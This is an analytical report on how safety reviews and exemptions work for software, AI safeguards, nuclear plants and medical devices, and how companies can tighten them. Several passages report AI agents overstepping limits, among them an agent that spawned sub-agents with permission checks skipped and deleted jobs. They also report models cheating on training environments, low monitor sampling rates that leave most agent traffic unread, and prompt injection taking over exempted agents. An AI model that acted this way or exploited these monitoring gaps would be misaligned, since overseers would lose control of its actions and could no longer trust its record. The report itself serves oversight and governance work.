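Putting the data updates through the same tests as code might not have been enough either. CrowdStrike and Google had both released the faulty code through their normal procedures, and the fault stayed hidden until new data triggered it. A staged release tests code only with the data in use at the time, so new data needs its own staged release.

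These four cases show how far the damage from a fast update can spread when nothing limits the first mistake. They can't show how often fast updates fail, because companies write long reports about the ones that do. Before its outage, Cloudflare had refreshed its bot file every few minutes without a failure on that scale.

### How staged release limits the damage

Staged release, which Cloudflare already used for its software, limits how many people a fault reaches even if every reviewer missed it. The company sends a change to one group first, often called a canary group, then waits while software compares crashes, errors and other measurements with their usual levels.

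If CrowdStrike had first sent its rule to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. A half-hour pause before the wider release would probably have exposed this fault and the ones at Google and Cloudflare. CrowdStrike's rule took effect the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, and an automated test at Cloudflare detected the fault in three. If an open security hole does $10,000 of harm a day, half an hour's delay costs about $200.

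For faults that show up as crashes or errors, the evidence favours staged release and automatic checks over committee approval. The outages are a good reason to apply both to every kind of change, including data, settings and kill switches. DORA's warning against treating all changes equally is about how much human attention each change receives, so a company can follow it by releasing every change in stages and reserving its most careful reviewers for the riskiest ones. If an emergency stop has to skip the stages, the company should test it beforehand on every version of the software it runs.

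### Loud failures and quiet ones

Customers noticed all four outages within minutes, and the companies could not ignore them. A weakened AI safeguard is usually harder to notice, as with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters.

During the November outage, the bad file caused no errors on Cloudflare's older traffic software, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. Cloudflare's email filter lost one of its sources of information on suspicious senders and detected spam less accurately.

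Outages can also lead customers to remove safeguards themselves. A website that reroutes its traffic around Cloudflare comes back online without Cloudflare's filtering. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

Some remedies for outages could make unnoticed safeguard failures more likely. Google promised to make Service Control fail open, meaning it would still serve requests when one of its checks broke. That is reasonable for a quota check, because the worst result is usually some unpaid use. An AI developer that applied the same rule to a biology classifier would keep its model available when the classifier broke, but would also let dangerous requests through. If a safeguard has to fail open, its failure should at least set off an alarm.

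Staged release has a similar weakness, because a small first group produces few of the events that a safeguard exists to stop. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, and its classifier blocks one in 100,000, or 100 a day. The developer sends 1% of the traffic to a new version, which should then block about one request a day. If the new version blocks nothing, the developer learns very little from the first day, since even a working classifier would block nothing on 37% of days. The chance that a working classifier would block nothing falls to 5% only after three days. If the new version misses half of what it should block, the developer needs about 11 days to have a 50% chance of noticing, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm.

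These figures are illustrative, but they show why a half-hour pause at each stage is long enough to detect a crash but far too short to detect a failure in a safeguard. The developer has to wait much longer or test the safeguard directly.

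## How do exemptions take changes and releases past a review board?

Some changes and releases never reach a review board, even at companies whose rules seem to require it, and often without anyone openly refusing a review. An employee may believe that the rule doesn't apply, for example, or the rule may not cover the system where the change takes place. Recent cases at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic show how this happens.

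### Calling the change minor or not new

Review rules often apply to "new models" or "significant changes". Whoever describes the release therefore decides whether the rule applies, without having to ask for an exemption.

A model's name doesn't reliably show how much the model has changed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind updated its most advanced model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the name with a suffix. The update was better at writing code, but some early testers found it worse at other tasks, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. A company that required review only for new model names could release a similar update without review, though Platformer doesn't suggest that Google skipped one.

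An exemption for minor changes can also let many small edits through without anyone reviewing their combined effect. Platformer cites Drew Breunig, who went through a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude and found many "hotfixes", short passages that dealt with problems discovered after release. One told the model that Donald Trump was president, because its training data ended in October 2024. A company could reasonably treat each hotfix as minor and exempt it from review.

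Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as Claude Mythos 5 but runs with broader blocking classifiers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for invited users. A board that reviewed only new weights would not have reviewed Anthropic's choice of classifiers.

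Dismissing a warning has much the same effect as calling a change minor. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, called environments, and automated monitors flag any that let a model score highly by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to environments for roughly a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

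A dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, which a later section covers, is also about classification. A rule is harder to avoid if it classifies changes by their effect on the model's behaviour and safeguards, and if the board's own staff regularly check a random sample of the changes that requesters have called minor.

### Reporting that another department has cleared it

A manager who wants to release something may say that the legal or security department has already approved it. The listener often can't tell whether the department did approve it, or what it was asked.

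On 6 May 2026 a US federal court played recorded testimony about such a claim at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, had sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the Deployment Safety Board, the internal group that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026).

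Murati's testimony is about a false statement to one executive and doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about directors' duties and adds no evidence about what Altman did.

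Murati has since co-founded a competing AI company, which is a reason to treat her testimony with caution. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the directors removed him in 2023, so she was not simply siding with them.

Even a genuine clearance from the legal department might not have been enough to skip the review. Lawyers can say whether a law or contract requires a review, and perhaps whether company policy does. They cannot say whether a model is safe to release, which was the safety board's job. If the policy does let lawyers waive the review, the waiver should come in writing from a named lawyer. A chief technology officer can easily check this with one message, but a junior engineer who hears from the chief executive that the lawyers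 have agreed may not feel able to ask.

OpenAI's directors also depended on what management told them. Natasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she now works for Musk's Neuralink and has four children with him. Still, if directors hear about releases only from the people making them, they cannot object to a release they aren't told about.

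### Letting a partner release first

A company that supplies a model to a partner may require its own employees to wait for the review board, while the partner follows a separate release procedure. The partner may assume the supplier has already reviewed the model, and the supplier may regard the partner's first users as a small test that doesn't count as a release.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, testified in the same trial that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. Her testimony doesn't show that the early use harmed anyone or that the board would have stopped it.

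Once people are using a model, a review board can no longer keep it off the market by doing nothing. If the board objects, it has to ask a partner to withdraw a product. The supplier can avoid this by handing over the model, or its access key, only after the board has approved the partner's intended use. A contract alone is weaker, because the supplier may learn of a breach only from the partner's customers.

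Anthropic now asks outside organisations to commit to a set of security practices if they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. On 31 August 2026, it was still developing similar practices for partners that already had access to Mythos 5, which runs without cybersecurity safeguards.

### Using access that skips the review

Anyone who can edit a live system alone can skip the review. Twice within about three months, someone at xAI, Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok without proper review.

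In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was "working as it should", since anyone could read the prompt.

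Open prompts helped people find this edit, but only after it had gone live. The employee's unfamiliarity with the company doesn't explain why one person could change the instructions behind everyone's answers. If a company relies on staff to know that they should ask first, any new employee may make a change like this without asking.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

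xAI's two explanations describe different failures. In February, by Babuschkin's account, the employee simply didn't ask. In May, xAI said that its code review process "was circumvented", as Platformer reports, which means that a review existed and someone could get around it. A company can respond to the first failure by requiring approval. The second also calls for a technical lock, so that the live system rejects any edit without a second person's approval, whoever makes it.

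xAI promised such a barrier in May, in the form of extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a team that would respond to problems with Grok's answers at any hour. Only the extra checks would stop a bad edit before it reached users. Publication and monitoring can shorten the time that it stays live.

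There is some reason to doubt that xAI's promises were enough. Grok failed publicly again in July 2025, as a later section describes. Platformer noted at the time of the May incident that xAI had already missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework. In 2026, thezvi recalled Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. None of this proves that xAI failed to introduce the checks, and a company can require a second approver without having a safety department. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they would need a log naming the approver of each edit to know whether someone reviewed it.

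### Leaving traffic or a test environment out of scope

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters looks more like an accident than a decision to exempt contractors. Traffic from the contractors' platforms carried the internal-use flag that switched the filters off. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even people seeking help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, according to The Next Web. Most contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example on a red team, which is paid to try to make the model misbehave.

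An exemption that depends on a label covers everything that later receives the label. Someone who connects a new platform may label it as internal for reasons such as billing or routing, without knowing that the label also turns off a safeguard. Because nobody has asked to weaken the safeguard, the review board has no request to consider.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It is less clear how Anthropic found the gap. The gap closed in April 2026, the same month an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate breach that also involved its vendors, though this may be a coincidence. In that breach, a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work.

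With no log to consult, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

| Source of the flagged conversations | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-team exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

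Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The search was weakest for the red-team group, because an attacker with a red-team job would have been hard to tell from a colleague doing the same job honestly. If the 30 conversations came from those 378, and five of the 378 were real misuse, the sample had about a one in three chance of including any of them.

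Anthropic argues that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi disagrees with the general argument, because someone who already has most of the necessary skills may be stuck on a single step, and one good answer could be enough. Both can be right, since short conversations are more reassuring about a novice who needs help throughout than about an expert with one problem left.

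Anthropic also deliberately exempts some users from these classifiers. It says staff manually vet these users, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with the company's policies and how well it protects information. Contractors who came in through the flag received similar freedom without that vetting. Even a vetted exemption can extend further than intended if it covers an AI agent, because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page might take control of the agent. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. According to rud.is, Anthropic reasons that people already have a financial motive to hijack agents for free computing, yet no large operation of this kind seems to have succeeded.

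Low sampling rates can leave most of a system out of scope too. One of Anthropic's monitors reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions of common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. At 0.2%, an agent would have to make about 350 requests for there to be an even chance that the monitor had read at least one. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

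Evaluators sometimes turn a model's safeguards off on purpose, because testing a model while a classifier blocks dangerous answers shows how well the classifier works, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. After incidents it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic attached conditions to such tests in cybersecurity. By default the test environment must have no internet access, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor given these limits must end the run and alert a person if the model exceeds them. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had particular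 reason to want live monitoring because the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

### Never ending a temporary exemption

People grant exemptions to meet a deadline, complete a migration or debug a problem, and then move on to other work. Ending an exemption brings no benefit that anyone would notice, and it might break something.

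Anthropic discovered an old setting of this kind when an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Legacy instructions made that agent start other agents with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which turned off the usual permission checks, and one of these agents deleted the jobs. According to rud.is, this happened because nobody had revisited the instructions. It is unclear whether anyone had meant them to be temporary, but without an end date that intention would have made little difference.

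The second gap was that neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents were covered by logging or automated monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Either gap alone might have been tolerable, because permission checks could have prevented the deletion and Anthropic could have used a log to explain it. The company has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive systems.

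Even a careful company can accumulate forgotten exemptions. Suppose a team grants two a month, each intended to last one month, and forgets to end one in ten. After three years it has granted 72 and forgotten about seven. Roughly nine exemptions are then in force, and only two are still needed.

If an exemption expires automatically on its end date, anyone who still wants it must ask again and give a reason, and exemptions that nobody needs disappear. The system should enforce the date, since a reminder is easy to ignore. For access rights, a company can go further and remove permanent permissions altogether. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and had retired some old configurations.

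### What a sound exemption record holds

An exemption record should let someone who was not involved see what the exemption allows and when it ends. Suppose the purchasing agent from the first section needs to buy shelving for a new warehouse. Its limit is $100 per purchase, and the team wants to raise it for a month.

| Entry | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The users, systems and actions that the exemption covers | Orders from one shelving supplier, up to $600 each and two a day, by this agent only |
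| Reason | Why the ordinary rule would cause a problem | The manager who approves purchases is away during the move |
| Approver | A named person other than the requester, with authority over the safeguard | The head of finance |
| End date | When the safeguard returns without further action | 31 March |
| Substitute safeguard | What reduces the risk in the meantime | A clerk checks each day's orders that evening, and the $1,500 alarm stays on |

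The record of an exemption should list the users or systems it covers. If it uses an existing label such as "internal" instead, it also needs to include who may apply that label. The approver should write the record personally, so that nobody has to rely on the requester's report of what the approver said.

The substitute has to cover the risk that the exemption creates. The clerk cannot stop a bad order before it goes out, but can catch it the same evening, and the daily limit caps the possible loss at $1,200. A substitute gives little protection if it depends on the disabled safeguard. If the exemption turned off the agent's purchase log, for instance, the clerk would have nothing to read. Blocking and logging should have separate switches, and an exemption from blocking should normally leave logging on.

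Nobody can record an exemption they don't know about, such as the one Anthropic's contractors had. A company can find these exemptions by counting the requests that bypass a safeguard and comparing the total with what its records allow. Even a rough count would have shown millions of contractor exchanges with no exemption on file.

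## How reliable are people who decide that their own change needs no review?

In some regulated fields, the person or company that wants a change is allowed to decide whether it needs approval. US nuclear plants and medical device makers have screened their own changes for decades, and some universities let researchers decide that a study needs no ethics review. Their records give some idea of how often self-screening goes wrong, and why.

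### Researchers who exempt their own studies

Research on people in the United States normally needs advance approval from an institutional review board, an ethics board that usually belongs to the researcher's university. The requirement comes from the Common Rule, a policy that many federal departments adopted in 1991. They revised it in 2017, partly to reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators", according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

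The Common Rule exempts low-risk studies in set categories, such as many surveys and interviews with adults. Some of these categories still need a limited board review (University of Southern Maine, *Exempt Determinations*, 2019).

The rule does not say who decides that a study is exempt. The federal office that oversees it has advised against leaving the decision to investigators alone, because they have a conflict of interest. Universities have chosen different arrangements:

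- At UMass Boston, designated reviewers or staff decide. UMass Boston's *Worksheet* (2025) gives them a list of exclusions, such as research that involves interacting with prisoners.
- UC Irvine's board has delegated some decisions to researchers and doesn't review the studies that qualify, according to UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self Determination Process at UCI* (2024). Researchers still fill in a form, UC Irvine's *Protocol Narrative Exempt Self-Determination*, so that a quality team can check the decision.
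- Iowa State offers an online tool but bars teams with a conflict of interest related to the study. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) warns that the tool gives the right result only if every answer is accurate.

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, tested how well such a tool works in a pilot at 10 volunteer universities between 2014 and 2017. Investigators entered 542 studies into an online form, which took less than 15 minutes on average, and each university's ethics board independently reviewed the same studies. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, the aim was to compare the form's determinations with those of board staff. The results below come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, and some counts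 are calculated from its percentages.

| Outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Entered into the tool | 542 |
| Fully processed | 264 |
| Same determination as the board | About 214 (81%) |
| Different determination | About 50 |
| Different because the university was stricter than federal rules | At least 10 |
| Different because the investigator misunderstood the exempt categories | Up to 23 |

The 81% applies only to the simpler half of the studies. The tool flagged roughly 30% of the 542 for closer review, for example because they involved children or a teacher's own students. It flagged another 120 because investigators' answers suggested they were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

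The Association suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% without the stricter universities and the misunderstandings. That is a fair estimate of how well the tool's logic works, but it overstates how well people screen their own studies, because misunderstanding the categories is one of the main ways to get the answer wrong. Adjusting only for the ten stricter determinations gives about 85%.

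The Association doesn't report how often investigators exempted a study that the board would have reviewed, but the causes it gives for the disagreements suggest that this accounted for many of them. Where a university was stricter than federal rules, the tool presumably exempted studies that the board wanted to see. The tool also had too few questions about sensitive matters, such as drug use or crime, in studies that could identify participants. Its designers have since added questions on these matters, and studies that involve them now go to the board.

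Self-screening might be less reliable in ordinary use than in the pilot, where investigators gained little from a convenient answer because the board reviewed every study anyway. However, a disagreement with the board doesn't prove that the investigator was wrong, since boards make mistakes too.

### How a nuclear plant screens its own changes

Besides its rule for security plans, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has one for changes to the plant itself, 10 CFR 50.59, which dates from 1962. It lets an operator make a change without prior approval if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) sets these out. Most of them compare the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can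 withstand. The operator must apply for a licence amendment if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction;
- make a new type of accident possible;
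- make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

Operators first screen a change to see whether it could adversely affect a safety function or the analysis behind it. If it couldn't, the change "screens out" and isn't evaluated against the eight criteria. Otherwise the operator writes an evaluation against all eight. It must keep that evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

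Almost every change stops at the first step, screening. A typical reactor has about 475 screenings a year and only five full evaluations. Industry guidance recommends keeping a record when a change is screened out, but the rule doesn't require one, so the most common decision has the weakest documentation.

The NRC inspects a sample every three years. In 2009, its inspectors at San Onofre, a Californian plant with two working reactors, looked at eight evaluations and 15 changes that the plant had screened out as not needing an evaluation. At average rates, the plant would have made about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings in three years, so the inspectors would have seen more than a quarter of the evaluations but only about 0.5% of the screenings.

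### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison, which ran San Onofre, needed to replace the plant's four steam generators, the heat exchangers that turn the reactor's heat into steam. The project was expected to cost about $680 million. Each new generator was 23.6 tons heavier than the one it replaced and had 9,727 tubes, 377 more. Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59.

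Edison selected three matters for full evaluation, all of them methods of calculation. It had screened out the physical changes, so it answered "N/A" to the seven criteria that apply to them. It answered "no" to the eighth and concluded that it needed no amendment.

On 31 January 2012, operators shut down one reactor because a tube was leaking, 11 months after the new generators went in. Tubes had been rubbing against each other and their supports, and eight later failed pressure tests. The other reactor's new generators also showed unexpected wear. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC blamed vibration caused by the design changes. Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013.

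The inspector general found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison had described in its updated safety report but not listed in its screening. An experienced NRC inspector who reviewed the same chapter thought Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the chapter's 41 computer codes. Two NRC branch chiefs found unsupported claims, including one that the new materials were "a vast improvement". Edison had also replaced one stress analysis program with another without discussing whether the NRC had approved the new one for that use.

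The 2009 inspection had missed all of this. One of its three inspectors was still in training, and the other two had qualified only about 14 months earlier. The inspector who reviewed the steam generators spent two or three days on them, and it was roughly his second inspection of this kind.

After the leak, a more experienced specialist also missed the 14 changes. He checked that the changes in Edison's evaluation appeared in the safety report, but not that the evaluation included every change in the report. A reviewer who starts from the requester's list can find errors in it, but is unlikely to find what the requester left out.

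It remains uncertain whether Edison should have asked for approval. The inspector general found "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the right conclusion. In October 2015, the NRC staff's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, which answered a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, found Edison's conclusion that it did not need approval consistent with the rule. It also recorded a minor violation for the inadequate written justification and a more serious one for failing to verify the design. The NRC had investigated an allegation that an employee wilfully gave inspectors incomplete information, but did not substantiate it.

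### Would a full review have caught the fault?

NRC officials disagreed. The former head of the regional office thought reviewers would have questioned the design's steam limit, which allowed the mixture of water and steam around the tubes to be 95% steam by volume. No other plant was above 90%. He and his former deputy said the NRC would not have approved the design.

The acting director of the NRC's reactor office and the region's current deputy administrator both doubted that a licence review would have found the problem, which was caused by an error in a computer model. The deputy administrator pointed out that reviewers might have accepted the model's output without finding a mistake in its inputs or assumptions. In its own study of the event, the NRC concluded that the 50.59 evaluation had no bearing on the underlying design fault.

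A full review would have given the NRC a better chance of noticing the unusual limit, though the officials who were confident of this already knew where the fault was. Edison's staff didn't know about the error, so a more honest or careful answer on the form might not have revealed it either. People who decide whether their own change needs review can consider only the risks they know about.

The rule's wider record is better than this case suggests. By 2014, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and six had done so after a licence amendment. The acting director said the earlier replacements had caused no such trouble. A review of 12 years of 50.59 inspections identified 138 findings, none of them particularly significant for safety, according to the former director of the reactor office. The number of findings isn't an error rate, because it depends on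 how many changes inspectors checked and how well they checked them.

The NRC (2015) responded to San Onofre with a list of 17 actions, including better assurance that plants comply with 50.59. A draft NRC rule of July 2026 would give operators more freedom in a related area. They could depart from some parts of an approved reactor design without requesting an exemption if they met set criteria, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC found that some applicants had put unnecessary detail into the part of the design that needs approval to change, so even trivial changes needed approval.

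### Medical software with changes approved in advance

Makers of many medical devices in the US decide for themselves whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, they need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If not, they record their reasoning and make the change. This is awkward for software that is regularly retrained, because the maker has to decide again for each new version.

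In December 2022 Congress gave device makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the maker follows the plan, it can release the changes without a new submission. FDA guidance expects the plan to have three parts. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans and wants to retrain it once a year.

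1. The description of modifications states what may change. The company may retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and more types of scanner. It may not extend it to children or start detecting tumours.

2. The modification protocol states how the company will make and test each change. It covers where new scans come from, how the company keeps test scans out of training, what score a new version needs, and how the company will release it and inform hospitals. In this example, a new version must find at least 380 of 400 bleeds and raise no more false alarms than the old one.

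3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. More false alarms could distract radiologists from urgent cases, for instance, so the company explains why its limit on them is enough.

The pass mark works only if the maker can't keep testing versions until one passes by luck. A version that finds 92% of bleeds in the long run has only about a 1% chance of finding at least 380 of these 400. If the company tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is roughly one in four. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires fresh scans for each.

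A predetermined plan moves the judgement earlier, when the regulator can still object and the maker has no finished version waiting for release. The maker still has to judge whether each change fits the plan, but that question is narrower than whether the change is safe.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

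Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

In the US, the FDA approves the plan. Under the AI Act, providers of most kinds of high-risk system carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a company can both write the list of permitted changes and approve it. An outside body assesses some systems, including many medical devices. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, but a vague entry such as "periodic retraining to improve performance" could cover almost any change the company has made by then.

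### How far this carries over to AI safeguards

The number of changes is less of an obstacle than it might seem. A reactor's 475 screenings a year come to about nine a week. One part of Cloudflare's network has more than 50 staged releases a week, which is few enough to complete a short form for each. Changes that a program makes every few minutes need something closer to a predetermined plan.

AI developers could write criteria as specific as the NRC's. A team would need outside approval if, for example, its change reduced the traffic that a classifier reads, let more people switch off a log, or raised the miss rate on a fixed test set by more than half a percentage point. Using a number avoids arguments about what "more than minimal" means. The San Onofre inspector also wanted the NRC to define that phrase with a specific value. The team should compare each version with the last one that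 an outsider reviewed. If it compares each version with the one before, ten changes that each add 0.4 points to the miss rate will all avoid outside review, even though together they add four points.

The NRC's eighth criterion, on methods of evaluation, is especially useful for classifiers. If a team replaces a classifier and its test set at the same time, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better classifier or an easier test.

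Criteria have no effect if nobody realises that a change affects a safeguard. A screening form would catch a gap like the one in Anthropic's biology filters only if it covered new sources of traffic as well as changes to the classifier.

Keeping records should be easier for AI developers than for nuclear plants. Prompts, thresholds and permissions are mostly files or settings, so a company can log every edit automatically and compare the live system with the forms on file. This would reveal the kind of omission that the NRC's specialist missed at San Onofre. The log should include the changes that teams screened out of review and name the person who made each decision.

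Records help only if someone reads them. NRC project managers are supposed to review each plant's updated safety report within 90 days. The inspector general looked at 21 recent updates and found that the managers had reviewed five on time and nine others more than a year after receiving them. Only two of the reviews referred to the operator's list of changes made under 50.59. Two project managers called the reviews a low priority. An AI company could easily end up with a complete log that nobody reads, so audits need assigned staff and a deadline.

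Audits and penalties have to be considered together. Suppose a team saves s days by wrongly calling a change exempt, auditors check a share a of exempt changes, and they recognise a wrong answer with probability d. Breaking the rule pays off unless the penalty costs the team more than

s ÷ (a × d)

Suppose a team saves two days by wrongly answering that its change needs no review, and auditors recognise half of the wrong answers they check. If they audit 0.5% of changes, as at San Onofre, the penalty would have to equal 800 working days to cancel out the saving. No company would impose that for a wrong answer on a form. If they audit 20% of changes, the penalty would have to equal 20 days. Making the team send all its changes to review for the next few months would delay its work by about that much.

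Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, which seem to have been the main problem in both the ethics pilot and the San Onofre case. Edison lost two reactors, a far larger loss than any fine for bad paperwork, and the prospect of that loss did not prevent the error. Clearer definitions and a second reader would help more. Punishing people who report their own mistakes would make such errors harder to find.

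AI safeguards differ most from the other fields in how faults are discovered. A leaking tube forces a plant to shut down, but weakened AI safeguards often fail unnoticed, so an AI company can't treat a lack of incidents as evidence that its teams screen their changes well. Predetermined plans are also harder to write for safeguards than for medical software. Attackers, unlike bleeding in the brain, adapt to avoid detection, so a test set written into the plan a year ago may no longer represent the attacks that matter. The plan should require new attacks in every round of testing, and should expire if nobody has updated it.

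A company could also repeat the ethics pilot on its own changes. A second reviewer would classify a random sample without seeing the team's answers, and the company would count the disagreements in each direction. If 6% of the exemptions are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error, checking a random sample of 50 exempt changes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

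## Who reviews a change to the review rules themselves?

Suppose a seven-member review board needs five votes to weaken a safeguard but only four to change its own voting rules. Four members can then weaken a safeguard without breaking any rule, even if the other three object. They first vote to lower the requirement from five to four, and then use the same four votes to weaken the safeguard.

If four members can change the review rules, requiring five votes to weaken a safeguard gives no more protection than requiring four. Raising the threshold for rule changes to five doesn't help if four members can lower that threshold too, because they can vote twice, first to lower the threshold and then to change the rule. The five-vote threshold therefore has to apply to changes to itself. It also has to cover appointments and definitions, or the four could appoint two allies and have six votes,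 or redefine "safeguard" to exclude the one they want to weaken.

The philosopher Peter Suber examined rules that govern their own amendment in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He also invented Nomic, a game in which players move by changing the rules. Some rules start out immutable, but players can make one mutable and then amend it like any other mutable rule. The first step needs a unanimous vote, so changing the rule in two steps is no easier than changing it directly would be.

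### Protecting the rules without freezing them

A board can close the two-step route in several ways:

- It can require at least as many votes to change a rule as the rule itself demands.
- It can delay every amendment by, say, 90 days, so that nobody can rewrite a rule to get the current release through.
- It can require the consent of an outsider who gains nothing from the change.
- It can publish each amendment with the old text and the reasons.

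Publishing a bad amendment may embarrass the people who want it, but doesn't stop them from adopting it. A delay before an amendment takes effect works only if waiting would hurt the company. If the delay is 90 days, a company that can hold a release that long can amend the rule and wait.

The main objection to making review rules hard to change is that they go out of date. The table illustrates this. It assumes that the seven members decide independently, each with an 80% chance of supporting a sensible update and a 40% chance of supporting a harmful loosening of the rules.

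| Votes required | Sensible update passes | Harmful loosening passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 29% |
| 5 | 85% | 10% |
| 6 | 58% | 2% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.2% |

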